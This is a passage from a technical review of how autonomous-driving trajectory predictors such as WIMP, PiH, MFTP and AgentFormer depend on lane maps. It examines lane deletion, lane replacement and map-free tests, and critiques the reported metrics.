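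It is weaker evidence about XHGP, because Zaech and colleagues trained a separate network for each combination of inputs instead of removing inputs at test time. They also derived the manoeuvre labels from the map, including its turn annotations, which may have given the networks with a map some advantage.

Other studies leave out part of the comparison. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues removed lanes and road users separately in their recall test, but never together. *Frozen LLMs as Map-Aware Spatio-Temporal Reasoners for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2026) compares forecasts based on a vehicle's own motion alone, with neighbouring vehicles added, and with both neighbours and a map added. Adding the map improves accuracy, especially over longer forecasts. But the paper doesn't test the map without neighbours, so we can't tell from its results whether neighbours matter less once a map is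 available.

Even a complete test on XHGP would need more than one trained copy. In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor called QEANet five times on the same data with different random seeds, then estimated whether each surrounding road user improved or worsened the forecasts. A single copy gave consistent results when they ran it repeatedly, but the five copies agreed little more than chance would predict. Similarly, one copy of XHGP might follow the lead vehicle when its lanes are removed, while another with similar accuracy does not.

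The test also needs a control vehicle. In the same work, when Jost and colleagues removed road users that human annotators had judged irrelevant to the focal vehicle, the minADE of two other predictors, MTR and EDA, still changed by an average of 13% and 17%. Researchers should therefore also delete a parked car or another bystander from the scene without lanes. If that lengthens the forecast as much as deleting the lead vehicle does, the change has little to do with following the lead vehicle.

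## Replacing the lane a forecast is conditioned on

Replacing a lane with another real one avoids some of the unfamiliar input that deletion creates, because the predictor still receives a complete lane. *What-If Motion Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, by Khandelwal, Qi and colleagues, describes a predictor built for such replacements, the what-if motion predictor (WIMP). Unlike XHGP, which takes in all nearby lanes, WIMP bases each forecast on a single path through the lane graph, and a user can substitute another path without retraining the model.

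The group designed WIMP with planners in mind. An automated vehicle about to cross an intersection may need a forecast of an oncoming car turning left across its path, even if that turn is unlikely or illegal.

### How WIMP selects and uses a lane

WIMP first finds the lanes within 2.5 metres of the car's last observed position, widening the search if there are none. It extends each lane forwards and backwards through the lane graph and discards paths that largely overlap. It then ranks the remaining paths in two ways, by how many of the car's positions lie inside them and by how far the car has moved along them.

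Either ranking can mislead on its own. A car moving slowly across an intersection has many positions inside lanes that cross its path, though it makes little progress along them. A car next to a turn lane may make good progress along that lane without being in it. WIMP therefore takes paths from the top of each ranking in turn.

WIMP trains on more reliable lanes than it receives at test time. In training, the ranking uses the full 5 seconds of motion, including the 3 seconds that WIMP has to forecast, while at test time it uses only the 2 seconds of history. At the invented intersection, a car that turned right would usually be paired with the right-turn path in training. At test time, its history fits both branches, so WIMP may select the path straight on.

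WIMP uses only part of the selected path at a time. At each step *t*, it finds the path point nearest the car, *a*, and the point nearest a rough guess of the car's position a fixed time later, *b*. The guess comes from the car's motion alone. WIMP then combines the points between *a* and *b* using attention:

$$s_t=\sum_{r=a_t}^{b_t}w_{t,r}\,Vc_r,\qquad w_{t,r}=\frac{e^{q_t\cdot k_r}}{\sum_{j=a_t}^{b_t}e^{q_t\cdot k_j}}$$

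Here *c* is the position of a path point, *V* is a learned matrix, *q* depends on the car's motion so far, and *k* depends on the path point. WIMP repeats the calculation as it forecasts each new position, so the stretch of lane moves forward with the car.

A replacement lane can therefore affect the forecast only where it differs from the original within that stretch. Suppose the guess reaches 20 metres ahead of the car, which is 30 metres from the invented intersection. The two paths are identical over those 20 metres, so switching between them doesn't change the forecast at first. After one second of the forecast, the car has moved 10 metres and the stretch reaches the intersection, so the forecasts can begin to diverge.

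### Two scenes with replaced lanes

Khandelwal and colleagues published pictures of two scenes, each shown with the usual lane and with a replacement. Some forecasts moved to the new lane and others didn't. Even with the usual lane, some went straight regardless of where the lane led. In one scene the replacement lane ran through other road users, and WIMP's forecast didn't follow it but was based on motion history and traffic instead. As with XHGP, the pictures don't show how common these responses are.

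Ignoring the lane in some forecasts can be sensible because the lane may be wrong. The history may fit two branches equally well, the driver may change lanes, or the map may be out of date. The group shows three intersections where accurate forecasts departed from the mapped paths and suggests using repeated disagreements to find errors in the map.

Training also encourages WIMP to hedge. WIMP outputs six trajectories, and by the end of training the loss counts only the one closest to the recorded path. A trajectory that always goes straight adds nothing to the loss when another is closer, and it is often accurate because cars drive straight in more than 80% of Argoverse scenes.

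Hedging is less useful for a what-if query. With *X* for the history and traffic, *C* for the path and *Y* for the future, an ordinary forecast averages over the possible paths:

$$p(Y\mid X)=\sum_{C}p(C\mid X)\,p(Y\mid X,C)$$

A what-if query needs *p*(*Y* | *X*, *C*) for one path. If the history makes a right turn 10% likely, an ordinary forecast should give the turn 10% probability, but the forecast for "what if this car turns right?" should show the turn in every mode, perhaps at different speeds. If WIMP ignores the right-turn lane because the turn is unlikely, the planner gets no forecast of the manoeuvre it has to prepare for. When a lane is physically blocked, the best output would be a warning that the car can't follow it, but WIMP can only output trajectories.

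### Turns that the history does not reveal

A larger test used about 350 Argoverse scenes in which the car drove straight during the 2 seconds of history, then turned or changed lanes in the next 3 seconds. The table gives results over six forecasts.

| Predictor | minADE₆ (m) | minFDE₆ (m) | Miss rate₆ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMP, no map | 2.38 | 4.91 | 67% |
| LSTM with map | 3.01 | 2.64 | 51% |
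| WIMP, usual lane choice | 1.62 | 3.52 | 49% |
| WIMP, best lane in hindsight | 1.30 | 2.46 | 33% |

The two WIMP rows are the clearest evidence that the lane matters, because they differ only in the choice of lane. Using the better lane reduced minADE by 20%. The effect is probably larger in scenes where the lane actually changed, since the usual method must already have found the right lane in some scenes.

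WIMP could not achieve the 1.30-metre accuracy on the road, because choosing the best lane required knowledge of the future. Lanes chosen in hindsight also resemble those in training, so part of the improvement may come from more familiar input. Even with these lanes, which show where a car will go but not when it will brake, WIMP missed a third of the cases.

SAMMP, a joint winner of the 2019 Argoverse challenge, had a much higher minADE than WIMP in these scenes. On the full Argoverse test set the two were close, at 0.95 and 0.90 metres. This fits the idea that maps help most when the history doesn't reveal a turn, but SAMMP's architecture also differs, so the map may not explain the whole difference.

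The LSTM, an older baseline that forecasts in coordinates measured along and across the lane, had a lower minFDE than WIMP with its usual lane choice. The LSTM's average error was larger than its final error, which is odd because forecast errors normally grow with time. One of the two figures may be wrong.

### Training WIMP without the map

Khandelwal and colleagues also compared versions of WIMP with different inputs on the Argoverse validation set. Every version received the focal vehicle's history.

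| Other inputs | minFDE₆ (m) | Miss rate₆ | minFDE₁ (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map and traffic | 1.14 | 12% | 3.19 |
| Traffic only | 1.39 | 16% | 5.05 |
| Map only | 1.38 | 16% | 3.80 |
| Neither | 1.70 | 23% | 5.86 |

The group almost certainly trained a separate network for each row. Their paper gives a training time of about 28 hours on four GPUs for "each model", and the training command in their released code, *WIMP*, has an option that turns on the lane features.

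Leaving out the map raised minFDE over six forecasts by 22%, about the same as leaving out traffic (21%). With a single forecast, leaving out the map raised it by 58% and leaving out traffic raised it by 19%. A predictor without a map can spread six forecasts over several routes, but a single forecast has to follow the right one.

WIMP's way of picking its single forecast may exaggerate the difference. The group ranked the six outputs once, by accuracy on a validation set, so the same output is the single forecast in every scene. With a lane as input, that output can follow a straight road in one scene and a bend in the next, but without the lane it has less information for telling such scenes apart.

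SAMMP's results also suggest that 58% is too high an estimate of how much maps help in general. On the Argoverse test set, its single forecast ended an average of 4.08 metres from the recorded position. WIMP, which used the map, was off by an average of 4.03 metres, or 3.89 metres when trained to make only one forecast.

Map and traffic information overlapped less here than in the manoeuvre test by Zaech and colleagues. Traffic information reduced WIMP's minFDE₆ by 0.31 metres without the map and by 0.24 metres with it.

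This comparison is a retraining ablation, so it measures the value of map data, not one trained network's reliance on its map. Let *E* be the error, with the first subscript showing whether the network had a map in training and the second whether it has one in the test:

$$\text{value}=E_{\text{without, without}}-E_{\text{with, with}}$$

$$\text{reliance on removal}=E_{\text{with, without}}-E_{\text{with, with}}$$

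The value of the map for WIMP's minFDE₆ is 1.39 − 1.14 = 0.25 metres. WIMP's reliance on the map can't be calculated from the table, because no row shows a network trained with the map and tested without it. If WIMP's error in that test were 2.00 metres (an invented figure), its reliance would be 2.00 − 1.14 = 0.86 metres. The map's value would account for 0.25 metres of this, and the unfamiliar input for the other 0.61 metres.

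### The claim of causal understanding

Khandelwal and colleagues argue that WIMP's sensible forecasts from extreme inputs indicate "a powerful causal representation of driving behavior", and that it is therefore likely to generalize well. Their evidence is weak, and WIMP's failures in later tests on distorted roads count against the claim about generalization.

A predictor that ignored lanes entirely would also ignore a lane running through other vehicles, so rejecting an implausible lane is informative only if the predictor also follows a plausible replacement in the same scene.

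WIMP's design could also produce some rejections without any learned judgement. If a straight lane runs at right angles to the car's expected movement, the same path point is nearest to both the car and its guessed future position, so the stretch of lane shrinks to a single point and gives no direction to follow.

During training, the recorded path determines which lane WIMP receives, so WIMP can learn that cars end up in that lane without learning why drivers choose it.

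In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) study models that generate camera video of a drive under a chosen action. They argue that conditioning on an action is equivalent to intervening on it only if the recorded action carries no information about the world beyond what the history already contains.

Suppose drivers in a dataset turn right only when the crossing is clear, and the dataset doesn't record pedestrians. A predictor trained on it could learn that cars in the right-turn lane don't stop at the crossing. If a user replaces the lane a forecast is conditioned on with the right-turn lane in a scene where people are crossing, the forecast may show the car driving through without slowing. This would match the recorded right turns but not what a driver would do if directed to turn right in that scene.

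Zhang and colleagues reserve "counterfactual" for what would have happened in a particular recorded drive, which requires using the rest of the recording as evidence. They obtained the true outcomes by replaying scenes in a simulator under different actions, and the direct predictions of two video models did not match those outcomes. WIMP's forecasts use only the history and the substituted lane, so at best they predict the effect of an intervention. That is enough for a planner, because it has to act before the rest of the drive happens.

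### Newer predictors that accept routes

Later systems accept a desired route in other forms. *Promptable Closed-loop Traffic Simulation* (2024) lets a user draw a route for any simulated vehicle, and *ECoSim* (2026) accepts text instructions, such as to turn left. The network in *Fine-Grained Behavior and Lane Constraints Guided Trajectory Prediction Method* (2025) learns its "lane queries" internally rather than receiving them from a user.

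*RetroMotion* (2025) describes a predictor that first forecasts each vehicle separately, then revises the forecasts together. Its developers instructed it by changing the first forecasts. To request a turn, they replaced the last 4 seconds with a quarter circle drawn without regard to the road. The revised forecasts stayed on the road more often than the quarter circles, at 85% versus 64% for left turns and 91% versus 76% for right turns. In one scene, the predictor fitted a left turn to one car's lane and reversed the instruction for another car, which had no left turn available.

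These percentages don't show how many vehicles turned as instructed, and a predictor that ignored the instructions could also score well. Another test in *RetroMotion* replaced the last second of all six initial forecasts with that of the recorded trajectory, which includes the correct endpoint. minFDE fell only from 2.45 to 2.16 metres, which suggests that instructions have limited influence.

In *SD-RouteFusion*, Voloshyn, Martens and colleagues (2026) forecast the automated vehicle's own path from a camera, its motion and a navigation route. In a retraining ablation, adding the route reduced average error over 8 seconds from 2.19 to 1.96 metres. They built each route from the start and end of the recorded drive, so it contained information about the future. Using that information is more reasonable for the automated vehicle, whose destination is known, than for other cars.

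The full system makes one forecast led by the route and another led by the camera, and a learned gate chooses between them. The gate's choice shows when the system disregards the route, and the overall error falls to 1.82 metres. The camera-led forecast alone has an error of 2.59 metres, so it is a less accurate fallback than the network trained without routes, which has an error of 2.19 metres.

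In *Cartender*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied models that drive according to written instructions. They point out that a recording contains only one drive, so a model that ignores its instructions and one that obeys them blindly can fit it equally well. One released model, LMDrive, had an average error of 0.203 metres with the original instructions, but when they gave it two different feasible instructions in the same scene, it carried out both in only 3.2% of pairs. The same test would suit WIMP, using two plausible lanes in each scene and counting how often the forecasts follow both.

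Chen and colleagues also built a model with a gate that weakens an instruction when the scene doesn't seem to support it. With the gate, the model carried out 14% of infeasible instructions, down from 53%. In a related test, however, the share of feasible instructions it followed also fell, from 62% to 44%. Similarly, a lane-conditioned predictor that becomes more likely to reject impossible lanes may also reject more lanes that are unusual but possible.

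The distance at which researchers replace the lane matters too. *Instructions Before Actions* (2026) describes a test that freezes each scene 15, 5 and 0 metres before a stop line, then requests every legal manoeuvre with the same camera frames and motion history. When a WIMP forecast does not follow the replacement lane, testing at several distances would help to show whether the model rejected that lane or the new branch was still beyond the stretch of lane that WIMP uses.

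## Dropping map points near the true path, and predictors built to cope

WIMP can forecast a path that departs from the lane it receives. Some predictors are more constrained, because they build a list of possible goals or paths from the map and choose their forecasts from that list. If the map is missing the lane a car is about to take, the list won't include the right candidate, and the network can't choose it even when the car's motion clearly points toward that lane.

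### How a candidate is lost

DenseTNT (Gu, Sun and Zhao, 2021), one of the predictors in the random-deletion tests, selects among possible endpoints, called goals. It places goal candidates one metre apart on the lanes near the car, up to 3 metres from each centreline. It then scores the lanes and discards the candidates on unlikely ones. Finally, it gives each remaining candidate a probability, selects a small set of goals and draws a trajectory to each.

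The right goal can remain among the candidates even when a lane is missing. If two parallel lanes are 3.5 metres apart, the candidates around one reach to within half a metre of the other's centreline. A gap early in the path also leaves the goals beyond it in place. The loss is serious when the missing lane is a turn that contains the endpoint, because no other lane runs nearby.

*Learning to Predict Vehicle Trajectories with Model-based Planning* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2021) describes PRIME, short for Prediction with Model-based Planning, which chooses among whole trajectories. PRIME searches the lane graph up to 140 metres ahead of the car, following the links from one segment to the next, so one missing segment can end the search and exclude the lanes beyond it. Along each path, a conventional motion planner generates trajectories with 35 final speeds and 9 sideways offsets, then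 drops any that a car could not drive. This leaves an average of three paths and 484 trajectories per vehicle. A neural network scores the trajectories and selects six, without adjusting them.

The list of candidates puts a floor under the error. With *C* for the set of candidate endpoints:

$$\min_{k}\lVert \hat{y}_{k,T}-y_T\rVert\;\ge\;\min_{c\in C}\lVert c-y_T\rVert$$

Suppose the car at the invented intersection ends up 15 metres along the right-hand branch, and that branch is missing from the map. PRIME's candidates reach 2.5 metres to either side of a centreline, so the nearest one on the road straight ahead is 12.5 metres away. minFDE cannot be lower than that, however well the network scores the trajectories. This limit is less strict for DenseTNT, whose last step outputs coordinates and could in principle place a goal away from every candidate. But its training targets come from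 the candidates' probabilities, so training does little to encourage this. XHGP also loses its routes into a deleted lane, though its decoder can still generate a trajectory from the motion history.

A predictor's candidate trajectories can miss the true path even when the map is complete. Song and colleagues show PRIME failures in which a noisy motion history gave the wrong heading or speed. The planner then generated trajectories from the wrong starting state, and the recorded path lay outside the set.

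### Adding paths that do not come from the map

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-inspired Hierarchical Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, added candidates that survive a gap in the map. Their predictor, PiH, starts from 80 paths, each 60 metres long. Sixteen follow roads on the map. The other 64, which the group calls free-move paths, are typical path shapes found by clustering recorded drives. PiH can shift each path by a learned offset. It then places 30 possible goals along a path, 2 metres apart, and scores them separately:

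$$p(\text{path},\text{goal}\mid X)=p(\text{path}\mid X)\;p(\text{goal}\mid\text{path},X)$$

Here *X* stands for the motion history, the traffic and the map. If the right-turn lane at the invented intersection is removed from the map, one of the 64 shapes may still bend right at about the correct distance, and the car's motion can raise that shape's score.

The extra paths also help when the map is complete. On the validation set of the first Argoverse dataset, they reduced PiH's minFDE over six forecasts from 1.29 to 1.20 metres and its miss rate from 13% to 11%. Using 28 shapes did not improve minFDE over using none, but minFDE was still falling at 64, the largest number in the comparison.

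The clustered shapes contain no information about the road ahead, so some of them will cross pavements or oncoming lanes. PiH has to learn from the rest of the input when to give these a low score. Li and colleagues do not report an off-road rate, which would help show whether it does.

### The drop test

To test PiH, Li and colleagues removed up to 10% of the map locations in each validation scene, choosing them at random around the recorded future path. They ran PiH, DenseTNT and PRIME on the incomplete maps without retraining. The table gives the errors with the full map and the reported increases. The group describes these increases only in words and plots the full curves in a graph.

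| Predictor | minADE₆, full map (m) | minFDE₆, full map (m) | Increase with map locations dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| PiH | 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.2 to 0.3 times |
| DenseTNT | 0.73 | 1.05 | several times |
| PRIME | 0.92 | 1.30 | several times |

An increase of 20 to 30% would raise PiH's minFDE to 1.44 to 1.56 metres. DenseTNT has the lowest minFDE with the full map, but even a doubling would raise it to 2.1 metres, so the ranking reverses.

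Li and colleagues also say that PiH with 10% of the map missing still does better than MultiPath, an older predictor that chooses among clustered trajectories. MultiPath has a minADE of 0.80 metres and a minFDE of 1.68 metres. Their stated increase in error is consistent with this claim for minFDE but not for minADE, because PiH's minADE would rise from 0.70 to at least 0.84 metres.

By contrast, when Carrasco Limeros and colleagues removed 10% of the lanes at random, also on Argoverse, DenseTNT's minADE rose by only 5%. They used twelve forecasts instead of six, but that is unlikely to explain the difference between a 5% increase and a severalfold one, so the location of the gaps evidently matters much more than their number.

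It is also unclear what the 10% is a share of. If it is a share of the points near the recorded path, 90% of them remain, and DenseTNT should still have candidates within a metre or two of the right goal. If it is a share of the whole local map, all taken from around the recorded path, the deletion could remove that path from the map entirely. PiH receives 128 road segments per scene, so 10% would be about 13. The second reading fits the size of the increases better. The test would then delete the critical lanes, as in the four XHGP scenes, but score the predictor over a whole dataset.

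Li and colleagues designed both the free-move paths and the drop test, and the test targets the weakness those paths are meant to remove. Both predictors compared with PiH build their candidates from the map. A predictor such as LaneGCN would have been a useful third comparison, because it reads the lane graph but outputs positions directly instead of choosing from a list of candidates. Li and colleagues credit the free-move paths for PiH's stability, but they do not report the drop test for PiH without those paths. PiH's learned offsets might explain part of the stability, because they allow it to bend a surviving path towards the missing one.

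Two years earlier, Song and colleagues had run a similar test with incomplete motion histories, after retraining PRIME and its rivals on histories with points missing. PRIME's miss rate rose by only 3.6% in relative terms, compared with 30% to 40% for LaneGCN and a simpler baseline. PRIME needs little history because it generates its candidate trajectories from the map and the car's current state. That design made it the most robust predictor when history was missing but one of the fragile ones when the map was missing.

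### Training with parts of the map missing

Another remedy is to remove parts of the map during training, so that gaps are not new to the predictor. The most detailed recent test comes from *NavMapFusion* (Monninger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a system that draws maps and does not forecast motion. It combines camera images with road lines from OpenStreetMap, a free navigation map, to produce a detailed map of lane dividers, road boundaries and crossings. On nuScenes, the underlying system scored a mean average precision (higher is better) of 22.4% without the navigation map and 26.6% with it. The final version scored 27.2%.

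When the group randomly dropped navigation-map lines during testing, the score fell steadily. With more than 70% of the lines gone, it was lower than the score without any navigation map. The no-map score probably came from a separate network trained without the navigation map, in which case some of the shortfall comes from the unfamiliar input. Even so, a developer who expects maps this poor would do better to leave them out.

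A likely reason is that the network had learned to treat a missing line as evidence that there was no road. Monninger and colleagues say it sometimes relies too much on the navigation map, and they illustrate this with a night scene in which it left out a side road that the map lacked. The scene is weak evidence, however, because the version without a navigation map missed the same road.

Training with random gaps made the decline more gradual. Of the dropout rates compared, 10% was best over the whole range of test conditions, and it lowered scores little or not at all when the navigation map was complete. A rate of 30% gave more stable results than 20% when many lines were missing but lower scores when few were.

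Maps of the wrong place hurt the forecasts more than missing lines did. The table shows the results of supplying the navigation map from a different nuScenes scene.

| Navigation map in the test | Trained on correct maps | Trained with 10% wrong maps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 26.6% | 24.7% |
| From another scene | 17.8% | 24.0% |

Maps centred on a random point, often away from any road, did less harm, at 20.1% without the special training. A plausible wrong map is harder to recognize as wrong than an implausible one. The special training removed most of the harm but made results almost two percentage points worse when the map was right.

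The 24.0% with a map of another place is higher than the 22.4% for the system without a navigation map, even though the wrong map contains almost no information about the scene. Some of the improvement must therefore come from something other than map information, such as the extra network layers or the varied training. The same could be true of the improvement with correct maps.

These results support trying the method on motion predictors, but it would not help all of them equally. A network that takes lanes as input and outputs positions directly could learn to rely more on motion history when lanes are missing. PRIME's planner has no trained parts, so training on damaged maps would not restore the missing path to its list. PRIME's scoring network could only learn to pick the closest of the remaining wrong paths.

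### Forecasting without a map

Map-free predictors take no map as input, so removing lanes from a map does not affect them. According to *SIPTraj* (2026), most recent ones replace the lane map with a bird's-eye view built from camera and laser-scanner data, so they still depend on detecting the road. Others use only the movements of vehicles.

Predictors in the second group lack lane connections as well as the shape of the road. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Agent Motion and Inter-Agent Relation Learning for Map-Free Trajectory Prediction*, point out that two cars in the same positions may be about to merge, cross or follow one another, and that lane connections help to tell these cases apart. Their predictor estimates a goal for each vehicle and uses the relations between the goals in place of lane connections.

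A map can still help during training. *Digital-Twin Losses for Lane-Compliant Trajectory Prediction at Urban Intersections* (2026) describes a predictor that uses the map only in the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes, and needs no map afterwards. In *Map-Free Trajectory Prediction with Map Distillation and Hierarchical Encoding*, Liu, Xing and Wang (2024) instead trained a "teacher" network with the map, then a "student" network, called MFTP, without it. They trained the student to forecast the recorded paths and to reproduce the teacher's internal features. The student can partly reproduce those features because the tracks of other vehicles show where the lanes run.

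The table gives their results on the Argoverse test set. The last column is the share of forecast trajectories inside the drivable area.

| Predictor | minADE₆ (m) | minFDE₆ (m) | Miss rate₆ | On the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher with map | 0.80 | 1.22 | 13% | 99% |
| MFTP | 0.84 | 1.38 | 16% | 96% |
| Student trained without the teacher | 0.86 | 1.43 | 18% | 94% |
| Teacher, map removed for the test | 1.90 | 3.77 | 56% | 87% |

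MFTP's final error (minFDE) is 13% higher than its teacher's. Learning from the teacher closed about a quarter of the original gap. MFTP's minFDE is also lower than those of two older predictors that use a map, DenseTNT (1.45 metres) and PRIME (1.56 metres), on the same test set. However, MFTP misses more often than either DenseTNT, which has a miss rate of 10.7%, or PRIME, at 11.5%.

Removing the teacher's map raised its minFDE by 2.55 metres. The student trained without the teacher has the same design apart from the map modules, and its minFDE is only 0.21 metres higher than the teacher's with the map. By the definitions used for WIMP, 0.21 metres is the value of the map and 2.55 metres is the teacher's reliance on it. More than nine-tenths of the teacher's increase in error therefore occurs because it was not trained with the map missing.

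Even slight damage to the map might erase the teacher's advantage over MFTP. The teacher's minADE would only have to rise by 5%, from 0.80 to 0.84 metres. DenseTNT's minADE rose by that much when 10% of its lanes were removed at random. Liu and colleagues did not test the teacher this way, but if its error grew similarly, MFTP would be the better choice once about a tenth of the lanes were missing, and sooner if the gaps lay on the car's path.

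These averages come from 3-second forecasts of mostly straight driving, and curves are harder to predict without a map. In *GContextFormer*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2025) studied eight motorway ramps and argue that map-free predictors tend to favour the common straight patterns there and steer too little. Their predictor starts from 100 typical trajectories clustered from recorded drives, much like PiH's free-move paths. Its mean errors were 0.63 metres for minADE and 1.25 metres for minFDE, compared with 0.69 and 1.50 for TUTR, a similar map-free predictor. In the worst fifth of cases, the final error averaged 3.38 metres.

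GContextFormer's scores are based on the best of 20 forecasts, so they are not comparable with MFTP's, which use the best of six. They also don't measure how much accuracy is lost without a map, because its developers compared it only with other map-free predictors. They reasoned that a predictor that uses a map would differ in its input as well as its design.

A vehicle could produce both kinds of forecast and switch between them, but it would need a way to tell when the map is wrong. Voloshyn and colleagues built a gate that chooses between a route-led and a camera-led forecast of the automated vehicle's own path. They trained it on which forecast came closer to the recorded path. It chose the route-led forecast in 66% of test scenes. Always using that forecast would have raised the average error by only 0.09 metres, and the miss rate was 55% either way. The test data included some wrong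 routes, but the group gives no separate error for them, so the average may understate what the gate adds when the map fails. In one scene, both forecasts were wrong because a vehicle ahead hid a left-hand bend from the camera while a positioning error put the route on the neighbouring road.

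## Removing the whole map and scoring the difference

Removing the whole map avoids having to decide which lanes to delete. In *Beyond ADE and FDE* (2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues ran this test and proposed a single score for how much a predictor depends on its map. They tested AgentFormer (Yuan, Weng and colleagues, 2021), which receives the map as a raster image and uses attention to combine the motion histories of the vehicles in a scene.

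On 9,041 nuScenes samples, AgentFormer's average error was 1.86 metres with the map and 1.98 metres without it, a rise of 6.4%. Its final error rose from 3.89 to 4.21 metres, or 8.1%.

The paper reports using 20 forecasts over 3 seconds, which is hard to reconcile with these errors. The errors with the map match the 1.856 and 3.889 metres of the five-forecast version that Yuan and colleagues released. Their ten-forecast version has an average error of only 1.452 metres, and the best of 20 forecasts should have an even lower error. The figures are therefore almost certainly minADE₅ and minFDE₅, probably over the usual 6 seconds.

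### Map Information Effectiveness

Liu and colleagues call their score Map Information Effectiveness (MIE). With *E* for either the average or the final error:

$$\text{MIE}=\frac{E_{\text{without map}}-E_{\text{with map}}}{\sqrt{E_{\text{without map}}}}$$

A positive score means that the forecasts are worse without the map. For the average error, the formula gives 0.1196 / √1.9754 = 0.085, and for the final error 0.3159 / √4.2051 = 0.154. The paper prints 0.081 and 0.162. Dividing by the square root of the error with the map gives 0.088 and 0.160, which don't match the printed figures either, although this method does fit the paper's scores for straight and curved roads. The discrepancies are small, but some of the differences that the paper interprets are also small.

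The paper also describes the scores as improvements of 0.08 and 0.16 metres, but the actual differences are 0.12 and 0.32 metres. Dividing metres by the square root of metres leaves the square root of metres, so the score depends on the unit of length. AgentFormer's score of 0.085 becomes 0.15 if the errors are in feet and 0.85 if they are in centimetres.

The group chose the square root to reduce the effect of scale, but it removes only part of that effect. Suppose one predictor's error rises from 1.0 to 1.1 metres without the map and another's rises from 4.0 to 4.4 metres (invented figures). Both errors rise by 10%, yet the first predictor scores 0.095 and the second 0.191. A predictor can therefore seem more dependent on the map because its task is harder or because it forecasts further ahead. For the same reason, the score is larger for final error than for average error.

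MIE has no upper limit and no threshold for a high score. XHGP, whose error more than doubled at zero lane recall, would score 0.88, but we can interpret that number only as larger than 0.085. The percentage increase in error is easier to interpret and does not depend on the unit.

### One network or two

Liu and colleagues don't say whether they removed the map from a trained AgentFormer or trained a second one without it. They describe making two versions of each scenario, one with map information and one without, which suggests they used a single network. They don't mention retraining, and the released code's instructions don't list a nuScenes model trained without a map.

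The small increase in error suggests the opposite. A trained network usually does much worse when it loses a whole input. Removing the map from the MFTP teacher more than doubled its average error, as it did for XHGP. *HiMAP* (2026) reports a similar result for tracking identities, the labels that link one vehicle's positions from moment to moment. Masking these labels in the released version of the QCNet predictor raised minADE₆ from 0.65 to 2.00 metres and the miss rate from 16% to 52%. The paper attributes the worse performance to the unfamiliar input. Its own predictor, designed to work without identities, did better than most of the published methods that had them.

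By comparison, 6.4% looks more like the increase in error from training without a map. But a single network tested with and without the map could also produce it if AgentFormer made little use of the map, or if a blank image resembled some of its training images. The paper doesn't describe what replaced the map, so we can't tell from the published errors which explanation is right.

If the same network was scored with and without the map, the 0.12-metre difference measures how much that network relies on the map. If the scores came from two separate networks, one with the map and one without, the difference measures only how much map data helps AgentFormer's design.

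### Road shape and traffic density

Liu and colleagues also grouped the samples by road shape and number of road users. The percentage increases below are calculated from their published error values.

| Scenes | Average error, with / without map (m) | Increase | Final error, with / without map (m) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.86 / 1.98 | 6.4% | 3.89 / 4.21 | 8.1% |
| Straight road | 1.82 / 1.95 | 6.9% | 3.81 / 4.15 | 9.1% |
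| Curved road | 2.26 / 2.43 | 7.2% | 4.97 / 5.41 | 8.8% |
| 1 road user | 2.07 / 2.24 | 8.0% | 4.67 / 5.16 | 10.3% |
| 2–3 road users | 2.02 / 2.16 | 6.9% | 4.30 / 4.72 | 9.8% |
| 4–8 road users | 1.86 / 1.98 | 6.3% | 3.88 / 4.15 | 7.0% |
| 9 or more | 1.82 / 1.98 | 9.0% | 3.71 / 4.17 | 12.4% |

Removing the map on curved roads raised the average error by 7.2% and the final error by 8.8%. The paper's text gives larger increases, from 1.95 to 2.42 metres (24%) for the average error and from 4.15 to 5.41 metres (30%) for the final error. In the paper's table, however, the two starting figures are for straight roads without a map, so the text compares straight roads with curved ones, both without a map.

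Curves are clearly harder to forecast, but there is little evidence in the table that AgentFormer depends more on the map there. The MIE scores are 17% higher on curved roads for the average error and 11% higher for the final error. But in percentage terms, removing the map raised the average error only slightly more on curved roads, and it raised the final error slightly less. Much of the difference in MIE comes from the larger errors that AgentFormer makes on curves even with the map.

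Even these small differences are uncertain. If every sample were on either a straight or a curved road, the overall increase would lie between the increases for the two groups. Instead it is below both, at 6.4% against 6.9% and 7.2% for the average error. This mismatch is larger than the difference between straight and curved roads. Some samples may belong to neither group, or the breakdown may come from a separate run.

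The differences by traffic density are larger. Scenes with nine or more road users have lower error than those with four to eight when the predictor has the map, but about the same error when it doesn't. Liu and colleagues suggest that additional road users can mislead the predictor and that the map helps it filter them out.

Jost and colleagues' work on another predictor, QEANet, makes this plausible. They found that a few surrounding road users improved its forecasts while many others made them worse, so that on unfamiliar scenes the two effects nearly cancelled out. But they kept the map throughout, so their result doesn't show that a map reduces the harm.

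Busy scenes may also differ in other ways, such as having more intersections, where the map shows which turns are possible. Removing road users from the same scenes, both with and without the map, would help separate the two explanations.

### The claim of "dangerous over-reliance"

Liu and colleagues conclude from the overall result and a pair of pictures of an intersection that current predictors show a "dangerous over-reliance on semantic map data". A rise of 6% to 8% is weak support for this. The rise comes from one predictor, released in 2021, and newer ones such as LAformer are much more accurate with the full map.

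Calling reliance excessive also requires a standard for how much reliance is appropriate. A reasonable standard is that AgentFormer, when its map is removed, should do no worse than a version trained without a map. The paper reports only one set of errors without the map, so we can't tell whether AgentFormer meets this standard.

An average increase of 12 centimetres could still hide serious failures. If removing the map had no effect in 95% of samples and added 2.4 metres in the other 5%, the average would still rise by 12 centimetres. The best-of-five score may hide other failures, since leaving the map out of training raised the error of WIMP's single forecast much more than the error of its best of six.

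The direct evidence of danger is two intersection scenes that the group selected as extreme cases. AgentFormer's forecasts led to collisions in both scenes even with the map, and the group reports more collisions without it. These scenes show that AgentFormer can fail badly, but not how often the missing map is responsible. Collision rates for all 9,041 samples, with and without the map, would have been much stronger evidence.

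### Disturbing every input by half its range

A predictor can also react strongly to a wrong map even if it loses little accuracy without one. In *Hacking Predictors Means Hacking Cars*, Gibson, Babazadeh and colleagues (2024) disturbed the inputs of AgentFormer and Trajectron++ one at a time and measured the percentage increase in average error. They trained both predictors on mini-nuScenes, a small subset of nuScenes.

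Each disturbance was half the input's range, so that inputs with different units could be compared. Positions had a range of 80 metres, so their disturbance was 40 metres. The disturbance was 15 metres per second for speed and 0.5 for each value in the map image, where values had a range of 1.
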